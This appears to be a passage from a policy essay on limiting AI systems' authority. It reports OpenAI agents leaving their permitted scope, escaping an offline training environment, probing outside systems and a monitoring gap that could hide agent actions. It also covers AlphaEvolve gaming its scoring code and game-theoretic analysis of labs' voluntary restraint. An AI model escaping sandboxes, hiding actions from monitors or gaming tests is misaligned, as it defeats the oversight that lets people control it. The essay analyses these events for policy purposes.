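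In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues consider the feedback loops in AI research weak. In a feedback loop, better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. If a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another 3%, which produces another 0.9%, and so on, the total is about 14%. If each gain were nine-tenths of the previous one instead of three-tenths, the total would be 100%, and if each gain were as large as the previous one, the total would keep growing without limit.

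How much a laboratory loses by withholding authority from its research agents depends largely on the strength of this loop. It loses the work the agents would have done and, if the loop is strong, all the later improvements that work would have made possible. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures don't show how strong the loop is, because they measure how much work agents do, not how much faster the models improve.

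### AlphaEvolve: proposals with an automatic test

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gets some of the value of AI research with much narrower permissions. People define a problem and supply an automatic test. Language models write programs to solve the problem, and the test runs and scores each one. The system keeps the best programs and returns them to the models to improve. It can repeat this thousands of times without anyone approving a step, but it cannot put a program into use.

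One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to improve how Google assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A job that needs a lot of memory but little processing power can leave a machine with idle processors that no other job can use. AlphaEvolve wrote a short function that scores how well each job fits each machine, and tested versions of it in a simulator using past records. Google engineers chose to deploy the result, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

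The deployed function has authority over compute because it decides where jobs go without human approval, but AlphaEvolve does not, because its involvement ended when it proposed the code. Google preferred this function to a neural network trained for the same task partly because engineers could read it, predict what it would do and fix it.

AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to do one step in training Gemini, the family of models it runs on. The step became 23% faster and total training time fell by 1%, which suggests that the step had taken only about 5% of that time. An AI system therefore helped speed up the training of its successors without permission to change that training. Engineers could confirm that the new code gave the right answers before using it, and a faster calculation that gives the same answers does not change what the model learns.

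The method depends on the quality of the test. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner found that AlphaEvolve was good at exploiting weaknesses in their scoring code, earning high scores without solving the problem. People could then correct the test and run it again. Research questions such as those Kirgis and colleagues used have no automatic test, and neither does the question of whether a change in training makes a model more honest. AlphaEvolve shows that a narrow grant can be valuable for engineering problems with measurable results, but it provides no evidence about the judgement that open-ended research needs.

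### OpenAI withdraws permissions

In 2026 OpenAI took away some of its agents' permissions, after disclosing several incidents in which they went beyond their permitted scope and reached outside systems without authorisation. These restrictions amount to a test of what a leading laboratory loses by withholding authority from its agents.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI withheld or restored |
|---|---|
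| July | Paused frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored a more limited way to run code |
| By 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold |
| 20 September | Paused frontier training, then extended the pause to evaluation and other tool use by its most capable models |
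| 1 October | Resumed training and internal use of those models |
| 18 November | Still trained frontier models without live internet access |

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the July pause was broad at first and narrowed as staff reviewed each research workload to decide whether it could safely resume. They moved safety research to the new environments first. A significant number of other workloads were still waiting in mid-August, and the largest planned run did not restart until 28 August.

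OpenAI had already removed live internet access from frontier training by the time of the September pause. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's statement that it had built an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web where models can practise browsing, searching and using applications. A model got outside that environment on 20 September, so the company had forbidden live access without preventing it. OpenAI then spent the pause strengthening the environment.

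OpenAI said while training was paused that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also expected to have to pause again as AI develops. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed 11 days after the pause began.

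OpenAI published its own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October. The company had assigned teams of agents running on its strongest models to find ways out of the new environment. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the search used hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, some of which let them escape their isolated environments. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and informed the makers of the affected software.

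Such tests can find weaknesses but cannot show that none remain. Engineers can test an escape route that an agent reports, but they have nothing to check if it finds one and doesn't report it. OpenAI was relying on the models it wanted to contain, or closely related ones, to report how they might escape.

### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but has not published a total. The available figures cover only parts of it.

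Outside experts told Fortune in early August that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The agents' search for weaknesses in September may have cost a similar amount. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 500 billion tokens would cost $5 million.

While a model runs, detectors check its internal activity at every token, and more powerful automated investigators look into anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers (running a model to produce output). With a fixed number of chips for that work, OpenAI can do about 83% (1/1.2) of what it could do without monitoring. In the example of 100 experiments a day, a laboratory that monitored everything would run 83, while one whose staff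 approved each experiment would run 10. The loss would be smaller for experiments that spend much of their computing on updating the model, since the estimate covers only inference.

Time is probably the larger loss. The August and September pauses add up to 25 days, about a third of the time between late July and 1 October. OpenAI lost less than 25 days of research, because the August pause applied only to one kind of training on the latest models, and Fortune reports that other research and work on customer products continued. The company also began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, between the two pauses. It held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow its releases.

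The lack of live internet access seems to have hindered OpenAI much less than the pauses did. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not consider live access necessary for training or for most evaluation. The company has a motive to understate the burden of its precautions, but it had kept them for seven weeks after restarting, while competing with other laboratories. This is evidence that an AI system can learn to act without authority over the outside world, although OpenAI has not published a comparison of models trained with and without live access.

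A stored web leaves some things out. A model can learn to fill in a booking form on a copy of a hotel's website, but nobody receives the booking. OpenAI sells agents such as Dots that browse the web and run applications for users, so models trained offline will eventually act on real websites. Offline training gives the company more time to test the model before then, but the company also learns later how the model behaves when its actions have consequences.

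Anthropic made a similar choice in October. It restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and it stopped some public evaluations or moved them offline. Losing those evaluations makes its models harder to compare with others. The two laboratories compete closely, and both accepted this kind of disadvantage. But they did so after incidents that had embarrassed them, so their choices may not show what they would do without such incidents.

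### What stayed connected

During training, OpenAI's agents can still use browsers, coding environments and other software inside the offline world, and can communicate with other agents the company has approved.

After the July incident, OpenAI kept some outside connections for services that collect measurements, keep logs and check identities, according to Business Standard. Its test agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses they found in almost all of these services. OpenAI has since repaired the weaknesses and tightened the connections, but TechCentral.ie reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections.

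Physical separation would go further, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centres off entirely would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*). He doubted that the extra security would justify the expense. An agent might use the same connections that make a cluster convenient for researchers, so a laboratory cannot remove them all without slowing its own people.

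Agents could sometimes get out in testing, so OpenAI's case for resuming depended heavily on detecting them. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding their actions from its monitors. This finding doesn't rule out every route, and it holds only while the monitors work.

METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system in a pilot earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October.

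OpenAI has not announced a date or a test for restoring internet access. It says the restriction will last until its safety measures have improved enough, which leaves the company to judge when that is. How long it can wait also depends on whether its rivals keep similar limits.

### From training to internal use

Offline training does not place the same limits on the agents that do most of a laboratory's work. OpenAI distinguishes three stages for a model: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet trust the model's alignment. Once employees use the model for practical work, OpenAI gives it wider access and relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. The agents that write and merge a company's code are in the internal deployment stage.

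OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee them. Because the review happens only a few times in a model's life, it can take days without causing much delay overall. But it approves the model's access in general, and nobody approves most of what the model does afterward.

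Monitoring then has to catch individual mistakes after they happen. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Under the procedure it described in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the first warning sign. In that time, an agent running 100 experiments a day would start about four more, and the laboratory could discard the results. But an hour is also long enough to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to an outside server if the agent could reach one, and nobody could undo that.

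Postponing a model's public release also does not necessarily restrict its use inside the laboratory. Unless the company separately limits its staff's use, a model it considers too risky to sell can keep writing code and running experiments, including experiments to develop its successor.

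## Whether voluntary limits on AI authority hold under competition

A firm that limits its AI systems' authority has to guess what its competitors will do, because it loses more business when customers can switch to a rival that has dropped the limit. OpenAI's restrictions on its own agents, and the banks' blocks on other companies' agents, have so far lasted months rather than years.

### A game between two firms

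Suppose two firms sell similar AI services, and each decides every quarter whether to restrict its systems' authority or delegate freely. The table gives their quarterly profits in invented units, after the cost of accidents.

| | Rival restricts | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm restricts | 6 each | Firm 1, rival 9 |
| Firm delegates | Firm 9, rival 1 | 4 each |

Each firm earns more by delegating, whatever the other does. It earns 9 instead of 6 if the other does not delegate, and 4 instead of 1 if the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if the firms play only once, both delegate and earn 4, although each would have earned 6 if neither had delegated.

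Restraint can last if the firms meet again and again. Suppose each restricts until the other defects, then delegates for good. A firm that defects gains 3 in the first quarter and loses 2 in every later one. Let δ be the weight the firm puts on next quarter's profit compared with this quarter's. Restriction pays if

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (9 − 6)/(9 − 4) = 0.6. If the rival needs k quarters to notice the defection, the defector collects 9 in each of them and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.6. With four quarters to detection, δ has to be at least 0.88.

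Ordinary interest rates barely reduce the discount factor δ, because a firm that discounts profits by 10% a year still has a quarterly δ of about 0.97. Expecting the race to end soon reduces it much more. If a firm thinks there is a 15% chance each quarter that somebody takes a lead no one can close, its δ is at most 0.85. Restraint then holds if rivals notice cheating within three quarters, but not if they take four.

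A penalty can make firms restrict AI authority even if they don't trust each other. If a firm expects to pay more than 3 for delegating, it earns less than 6 by delegating against a restrained rival and less than 1 against an unrestrained one, so it restricts in both cases. Because this depends on the expected penalty, a fine that reaches one offender in ten has to exceed 30. Smaller penalties still help, since an expected penalty of 1 lowers the necessary δ from 0.6 to 0.4.

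Penalties may also weaken when everyone breaks the rule, since a regulator can suspend one company more easily than a whole industry. Suppose the penalty is 4 for a firm that delegates alone, but only 2 for each firm if both delegate. Delegating alone then earns 5, less than the 6 each firm gets if both hold back. Holding back alone earns 1, less than the 2 each gets if both delegate. Each firm now wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, that finds a similar situation in a race between two powers. In this situation, called Trust, both sides prefer to pause but fear that the other will exploit them. In another case, Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The symmetrical table above cannot produce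 that result, and real races are seldom symmetrical.

The payoffs in the table also depend on the assumption that both firms do better when both show restraint than when both delegate. If accidents mostly hurt outsiders, two firms that delegate might earn 7 each instead of 4. Then only an outside penalty would give them a reason to restrain themselves or each other, however patient they were.

### More than two actors

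Agreement gets harder as the number of actors grows. If 20 actors each have an independent 5% chance of defecting, the chance that at least one defects is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

| Number of actors | Each 1% likely to defect | Each 5% likely to defect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |

If 20 actors decide independently, keeping the chance of any defection below 10% requires each to be no more than about 0.5% likely to defect. In practice, their decisions are not independent. One regulator can make all of them more careful at once. One defection can also set off others, which raises the number of defections but not the chance of a first one.

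The effect of a single defection depends on the kind of harm. If one small bank out of 20 lets AI agents move money freely, it puts its own customers at risk, but the other 19 banks' limits still protect everyone else. If one of 20 laboratories loses control of a system that can copy itself and break into other companies' computers, the restraint of the other 19 protects nobody. Voluntary limits are therefore weakest against harm that can spread this way, because preventing it requires every actor to comply. The number of actors who must comply depends on who can cause the harm. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, but millions of people use them, and many coding-agent users turned off their approval prompts as soon as the software let them.

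### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The clearest test of a unilateral pledge so far is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required, and it committed the company to pausing if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version that drops this commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the main justification as a collective action problem, since the risk from AI depends on what every leading developer does. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

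Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it released the new version. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Politicians had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and growth. And some safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND standard for protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers, which RAND describes as "currently not possible".

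The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the company's own targets are now public goals that it grades itself on, not hard commitments. By July the policy had reached version 3.4 (2026), which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The game gives some support to dropping an unconditional pledge. If a firm restricts whatever happens, its rival can delegate and earn 9 every quarter without being punished, while the firm earns 1. The rival therefore has no reason to restrict. A conditional pledge ("we will hold back as long as you do") gives it a reason, but only if it can see when the condition holds and believes the firm will keep its side.

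The change put trust in safety commitments at risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider laboratories' safety promises worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, argues that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking its word, but it also means that the old pledge was never as firm as readers thought, and that rivals who had read it closely would have known this.

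Anthropic also kept a commitment in May 2025, when it introduced the stricter safeguards its policy required against help with chemical and biological weapons. It did so without waiting for other companies and at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. The limits that were easy to meet held and spread, but Anthropic gave up the most burdensome one before it had to comply with it. The policy is more about building and releasing dangerous models than about authority, but the same economics apply to a limit on what a model may do.

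### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic kept another limit when a customer tried to remove it. The company had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In January 2026 the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Only the second concerns authority in the sense used here, and that authority is highly critical because nobody can reverse a strike.

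Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, reports both sides' reasons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that frontier systems were not reliable enough to power such weapons. A person close to the company said that the systems behave unpredictably in new situations, which could lead to friendly fire or unintended escalation. The Pentagon said that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier making that decision. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

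On 24 February, the day Anthropic released its weaker scaling policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree, according to *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026). Anthropic refused on the 26th. On the 27th, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Semafor's *Anthropic-Pentagon feud escalates* (2026) had already noted that xAI and OpenAI took a softer line on these questions. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within about a day of the designation. Its published terms allow all lawful purposes but bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Existing policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons,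 so this clause adds little to rules that the department can rewrite. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and cleared staff involved. This limit is firmer in one respect, because a drone that has lost its connection cannot use a model in a data centre, but it does not stop a model in the data centre from choosing targets. In May the department announced classified-network agreements with several more companies, including Google.

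The courts reached different conclusions. In March a federal judge in California provisionally blocked the designation, and in August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public position. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) notes that a second designation, under a different statute, was before an appeals court in Washington. That court upheld it on 25 September. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that one judge dissented and that the company was weighing its options. According to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, the August ruling did not require the department to keep using Claude. A government lawyer had said that the department would finish withdrawing Anthropic's products by 30 September.

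The company kept its limit and lost the military as a customer. Other suppliers took the work, so the limit did not determine what the military may do with AI. There is no public evidence that any of these suppliers has let a model fire a weapon on its own, and the military says people made the final decisions in its war with Iran.

In the simple game, outsiders punish only delegation, but in this dispute a powerful buyer punished restraint. If a customer imposes a penalty q on each firm that restricts, firms must give the next round a weight of at least (3 + q)/5 for restraint to hold. A penalty of 1 raises that minimum from 0.6 to 0.8. At 2, restricting together earns no more than delegating together, so no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile.

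### Asking for a common pace

Within months the leading companies were asking for limits that would apply to all of them. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei (2026) argued for such limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He said this was needed now because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

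Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access like an employee's, then coordinate within democratic countries on safety standards and limits on progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and Altman promised to match the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Such a limit would not restrict internal deployment, which is the hardest kind for rivals to observe.

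In the game, embedded evaluators shorten the time to detection. If they reported a defection within one quarter instead of four, restraint would need a δ of 0.6 instead of 0.88. That benefit depends on what they can see and who pays them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a largely sympathetic reply to Amodei's later proposals, thezvi says that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an unsympathetic opinion piece in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with a contract that large could lose it by reporting its client.

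The second step may conflict with competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal whatever their purpose, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. A joint promise to slow down looks like a restriction of output, so a court might refuse to consider the safety argument. A joint safety research programme, with each company setting its own timetable, would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. A firm that slows down alone doesn't face this problem. Competition law therefore threatens joint restraint that could last, at least without a government's approval, while permitting restraint by a single firm, which is the kind most likely to collapse. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines how US antitrust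 policy could allow this cooperation.

Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would tie pauses to evidence. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models until someone understands and fixes the problem. The legal risk is lowest when pauses are purely voluntary and grows as the commitment becomes more binding. The scheme also needs a test with clear results, which Anthropic found it lacked.

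The cartel objection is economic as well as legal. Rules that cost a large company little can keep small ones out, and companies that have just built the best models gain from a rule that preserves their lead. The American Conservative makes this argument about Amodei's proposals and adds that open models may be the real competitive threat to his company. The danger may still exist, but the objection is a reason to prefer limits on specific dangerous permissions, which a new firm can follow at little expense, to general limits on growth.

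Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The companies instead got the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that six of them signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models during training and use, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The accord has no formal means of enforcement.

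The accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to have the internal team and auditor in place by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These measures could make defection easier to detect, if anyone outside the company learns what the auditor finds. None of them stops a company from giving its systems more authority. A firm could satisfy all four layers while its agents ran every experiment and handled all its money, provided that it monitored them and they did not gain unexpected access to systems.

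Anthropic has meanwhile gone further on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation and describes steps the company has already taken. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says that no incident forced the delay. The company also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training each new model, during which staff may not use the model to research the capabilities of the next one. Amodei's proposed law would set a wait of 60 to 90 days.

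That wait is a direct limit on internal authority. If a laboratory takes 120 days to build each generation of model and the full wait is added to that time, 14 days lengthens the cycle by about 12% and 60 to 90 days by 50% to 75%. The real delay would be smaller, because staff can go on working with the previous model. The company has chosen for itself a limit that slows it by a few per cent and asked the government to impose on everybody a limit that would slow them much more. In the game, a firm that wants restraint but cannot count on others would do the same. The six weeks also look short beside the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

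Amodei thinks competition can also reward restraint. In the game, a reward of more than 3 for restricting has the same effect as a penalty of more than 3 for delegating. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own hiring experience, and he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies toward less restraint.

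### Markets, courts and insurers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect far more from ordinary institutions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a poorly controlled AI system makes too many errors to be worth using, so businesses have their own reasons to control it. But they do not claim that markets are enough. They write that races to the bottom on safety have been common in industries including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and ended when regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. In the game's terms, they expect institutions to raise the penalty above 3, industry by industry, before AI gets enough authority to cause a catastrophe.

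Self-driving cars provide the best evidence that voluntary limits can hold under competition. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month and said the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, kept its permits and now dominates the market.

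Courts have also begun to make firms pay for what their systems do, though the amounts have varied widely. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot that gave a passenger wrong advice about a refund, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline had to pay about C$800, too little to change any company's plans. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which the company's Autopilot was steering, although the driver had taken his eyes off the road and the jury gave him most of the blame. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict suggests that even when a system formally leaves a person in charge, its developer cannot always pass all responsibility to a supervisor who was not paying attention.

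Insurers willing to cover AI agents can ask what an agent is allowed to do and charge more for one that sends payments without approval than for one that only drafts them. If the higher premium adds $50,000 a year and removing the approval step saves $40,000, a firm will keep the step even if it doesn't care about public safety. But many insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes the standard policy forms that many US insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. A firm without cover bears its own losses and may become more careful, but it may also not notice the exclusion until it files a claim.

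Firms do limit AI's authority where they would bear the losses themselves. Data-centre operators seldom let AI change their settings, ExxonMobil lets its oil-field system only give advice, and the banks have liability as well as competitive reasons to keep agents out. In most of these cases, the firm would also notice a failure quickly and could tell what caused it.

Rare disasters are different because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $300 billion of damage, an amount in the range Amodei fears from a swarm. The expected damage is $300 million a year, but a firm worth $30 billion can lose only that $30 billion, so its own expected loss is $30 million a year. If delegating to the system earns the firm an extra $100 million a year, it delegates, even though the expected damage is three times its gain.

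American officials are relying on existing law for now. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and according to Baker Botts the administration's new AI task force is considering how liability law could apply to them. Amodei wants liability kept at full strength but thinks it cannot ensure safety alone. Companies' limited assets support his view, because a company cannot pay damages greater than what it owns. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds better for a company that sells refund agents than for one that trains a system able to attack the whole internet. They also leave out military AI, where the customer is hard to sue and cannot leave the market.

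### Rules that allow tools but not autonomous general systems

Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute, would make one limit binding on everyone. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that the danger lies in AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would stop the development of these systems but permit those that lack one of the three properties. A chess engine, for example, is intelligent and autonomous but not general, and an adviser that only answers questions can be general and intelligent without being autonomous.

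Aguirre's measures include caps on computation of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. He would also impose strict liability, which applies even without carelessness, on developers of systems that combine the three properties, with lighter treatment for systems that clearly lack one of them. In the game's terms, the liability rule is a penalty and the lighter treatment is a reward for building tools.

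Tegmark argues that nobody can win the race to build superhuman AI, because a country that loses control of such a system suffers along with its rivals. Each government therefore has its own reason to stop its companies from building one, as it already stops them from selling untested medicines, and treaties can come later. In effect, he is saying that the loss from delegating alone is already above 3. If he is right, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and leaders have simply misjudged the payoffs. The preprint that The New Indian Express describes reaches a similar conclusion, finding that the side that is behind stops racing when it believes that a catastrophe would be very harmful, not when its supply of chips falls. On that view, the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September could do more for restraint than export controls, if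 they use it.

Any such rule needs somebody who can see violations.

| What the rule limits | What an inspector must see | Who could see it | How easily a firm could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training | Number of chips, power use and length of the run | Chipmakers, cloud companies, government inspectors | With difficulty, at large scale |
| General ability | Results of tests on the model | Evaluators with full access | More easily, if models behave differently when tested |
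| Autonomy | The software and permissions around the model | The company running it and its cloud provider | Easily |
| AI improving its successor | Records of who or what changed the training | Evaluators inside the laboratory | Easily from outsiders, less so from staff |
| Power over payments, plants or weapons | Login credentials and connections | Banks, plant operators and their regulators; armed forces for their own systems | With some difficulty, if the system's owner wants to know |

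Computing is the easiest to monitor. A hundred thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to reach Aguirre's training cap and would draw roughly 140 megawatts with their cooling, so the site would be hard to conceal. But the cap becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a training run at the cap would produce abilities that would have taken nine times as much computing at the start, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap.

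Autonomy is the hardest to limit, because any user can write the short program that turns an adviser into an agent. A rule that allowed tools would therefore have to cover the programs around the model, including those that customers write. A provider could watch for such programs if its model ran only on its own servers, but nobody could do so for a model that people download and run themselves.

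The rate at which AI improves itself is nearly as hard to observe. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's proposal with two arms-control agreements. The 1963 test-ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. The later SALT agreements capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Only people inside could tell the difference, so any such rule depends mainly on evaluators having access.

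Narayanan and Kapoor object to limiting who may build a technology. They think such limits cannot be enforced once the knowledge has spread, and that trying to enforce them would leave a few powerful suppliers whose failure would affect everyone. If thousands of actors can run a capable model, it is optimistic to assume twenty actors with a 5% chance each.

A rule against autonomy would also ban agents that have no authority because they act only inside a simulation or on a copy of a company's records. Several products already on sale would probably count as autonomous, general and intelligent, so the rule would also stop the work they do now. A narrower rule could allow the agents but forbid particular connections, such as an unsupervised link to a grid control room or permission to change a successor's training. The owners of power stations and banks can see who is connected to their systems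 far better than an inspector can judge how general a model is, although banks have trouble spotting an agent that uses a customer's password. Those owners already answer to regulators.

This approach does not cover a system that breaks in without permission, as OpenAI's agents did, or a government that wants the connection for itself. For autonomous weapons, the body that would commit a violation is also the one best placed to detect it, and in 2026 that body penalised the supplier that tried to put the limit in writing.
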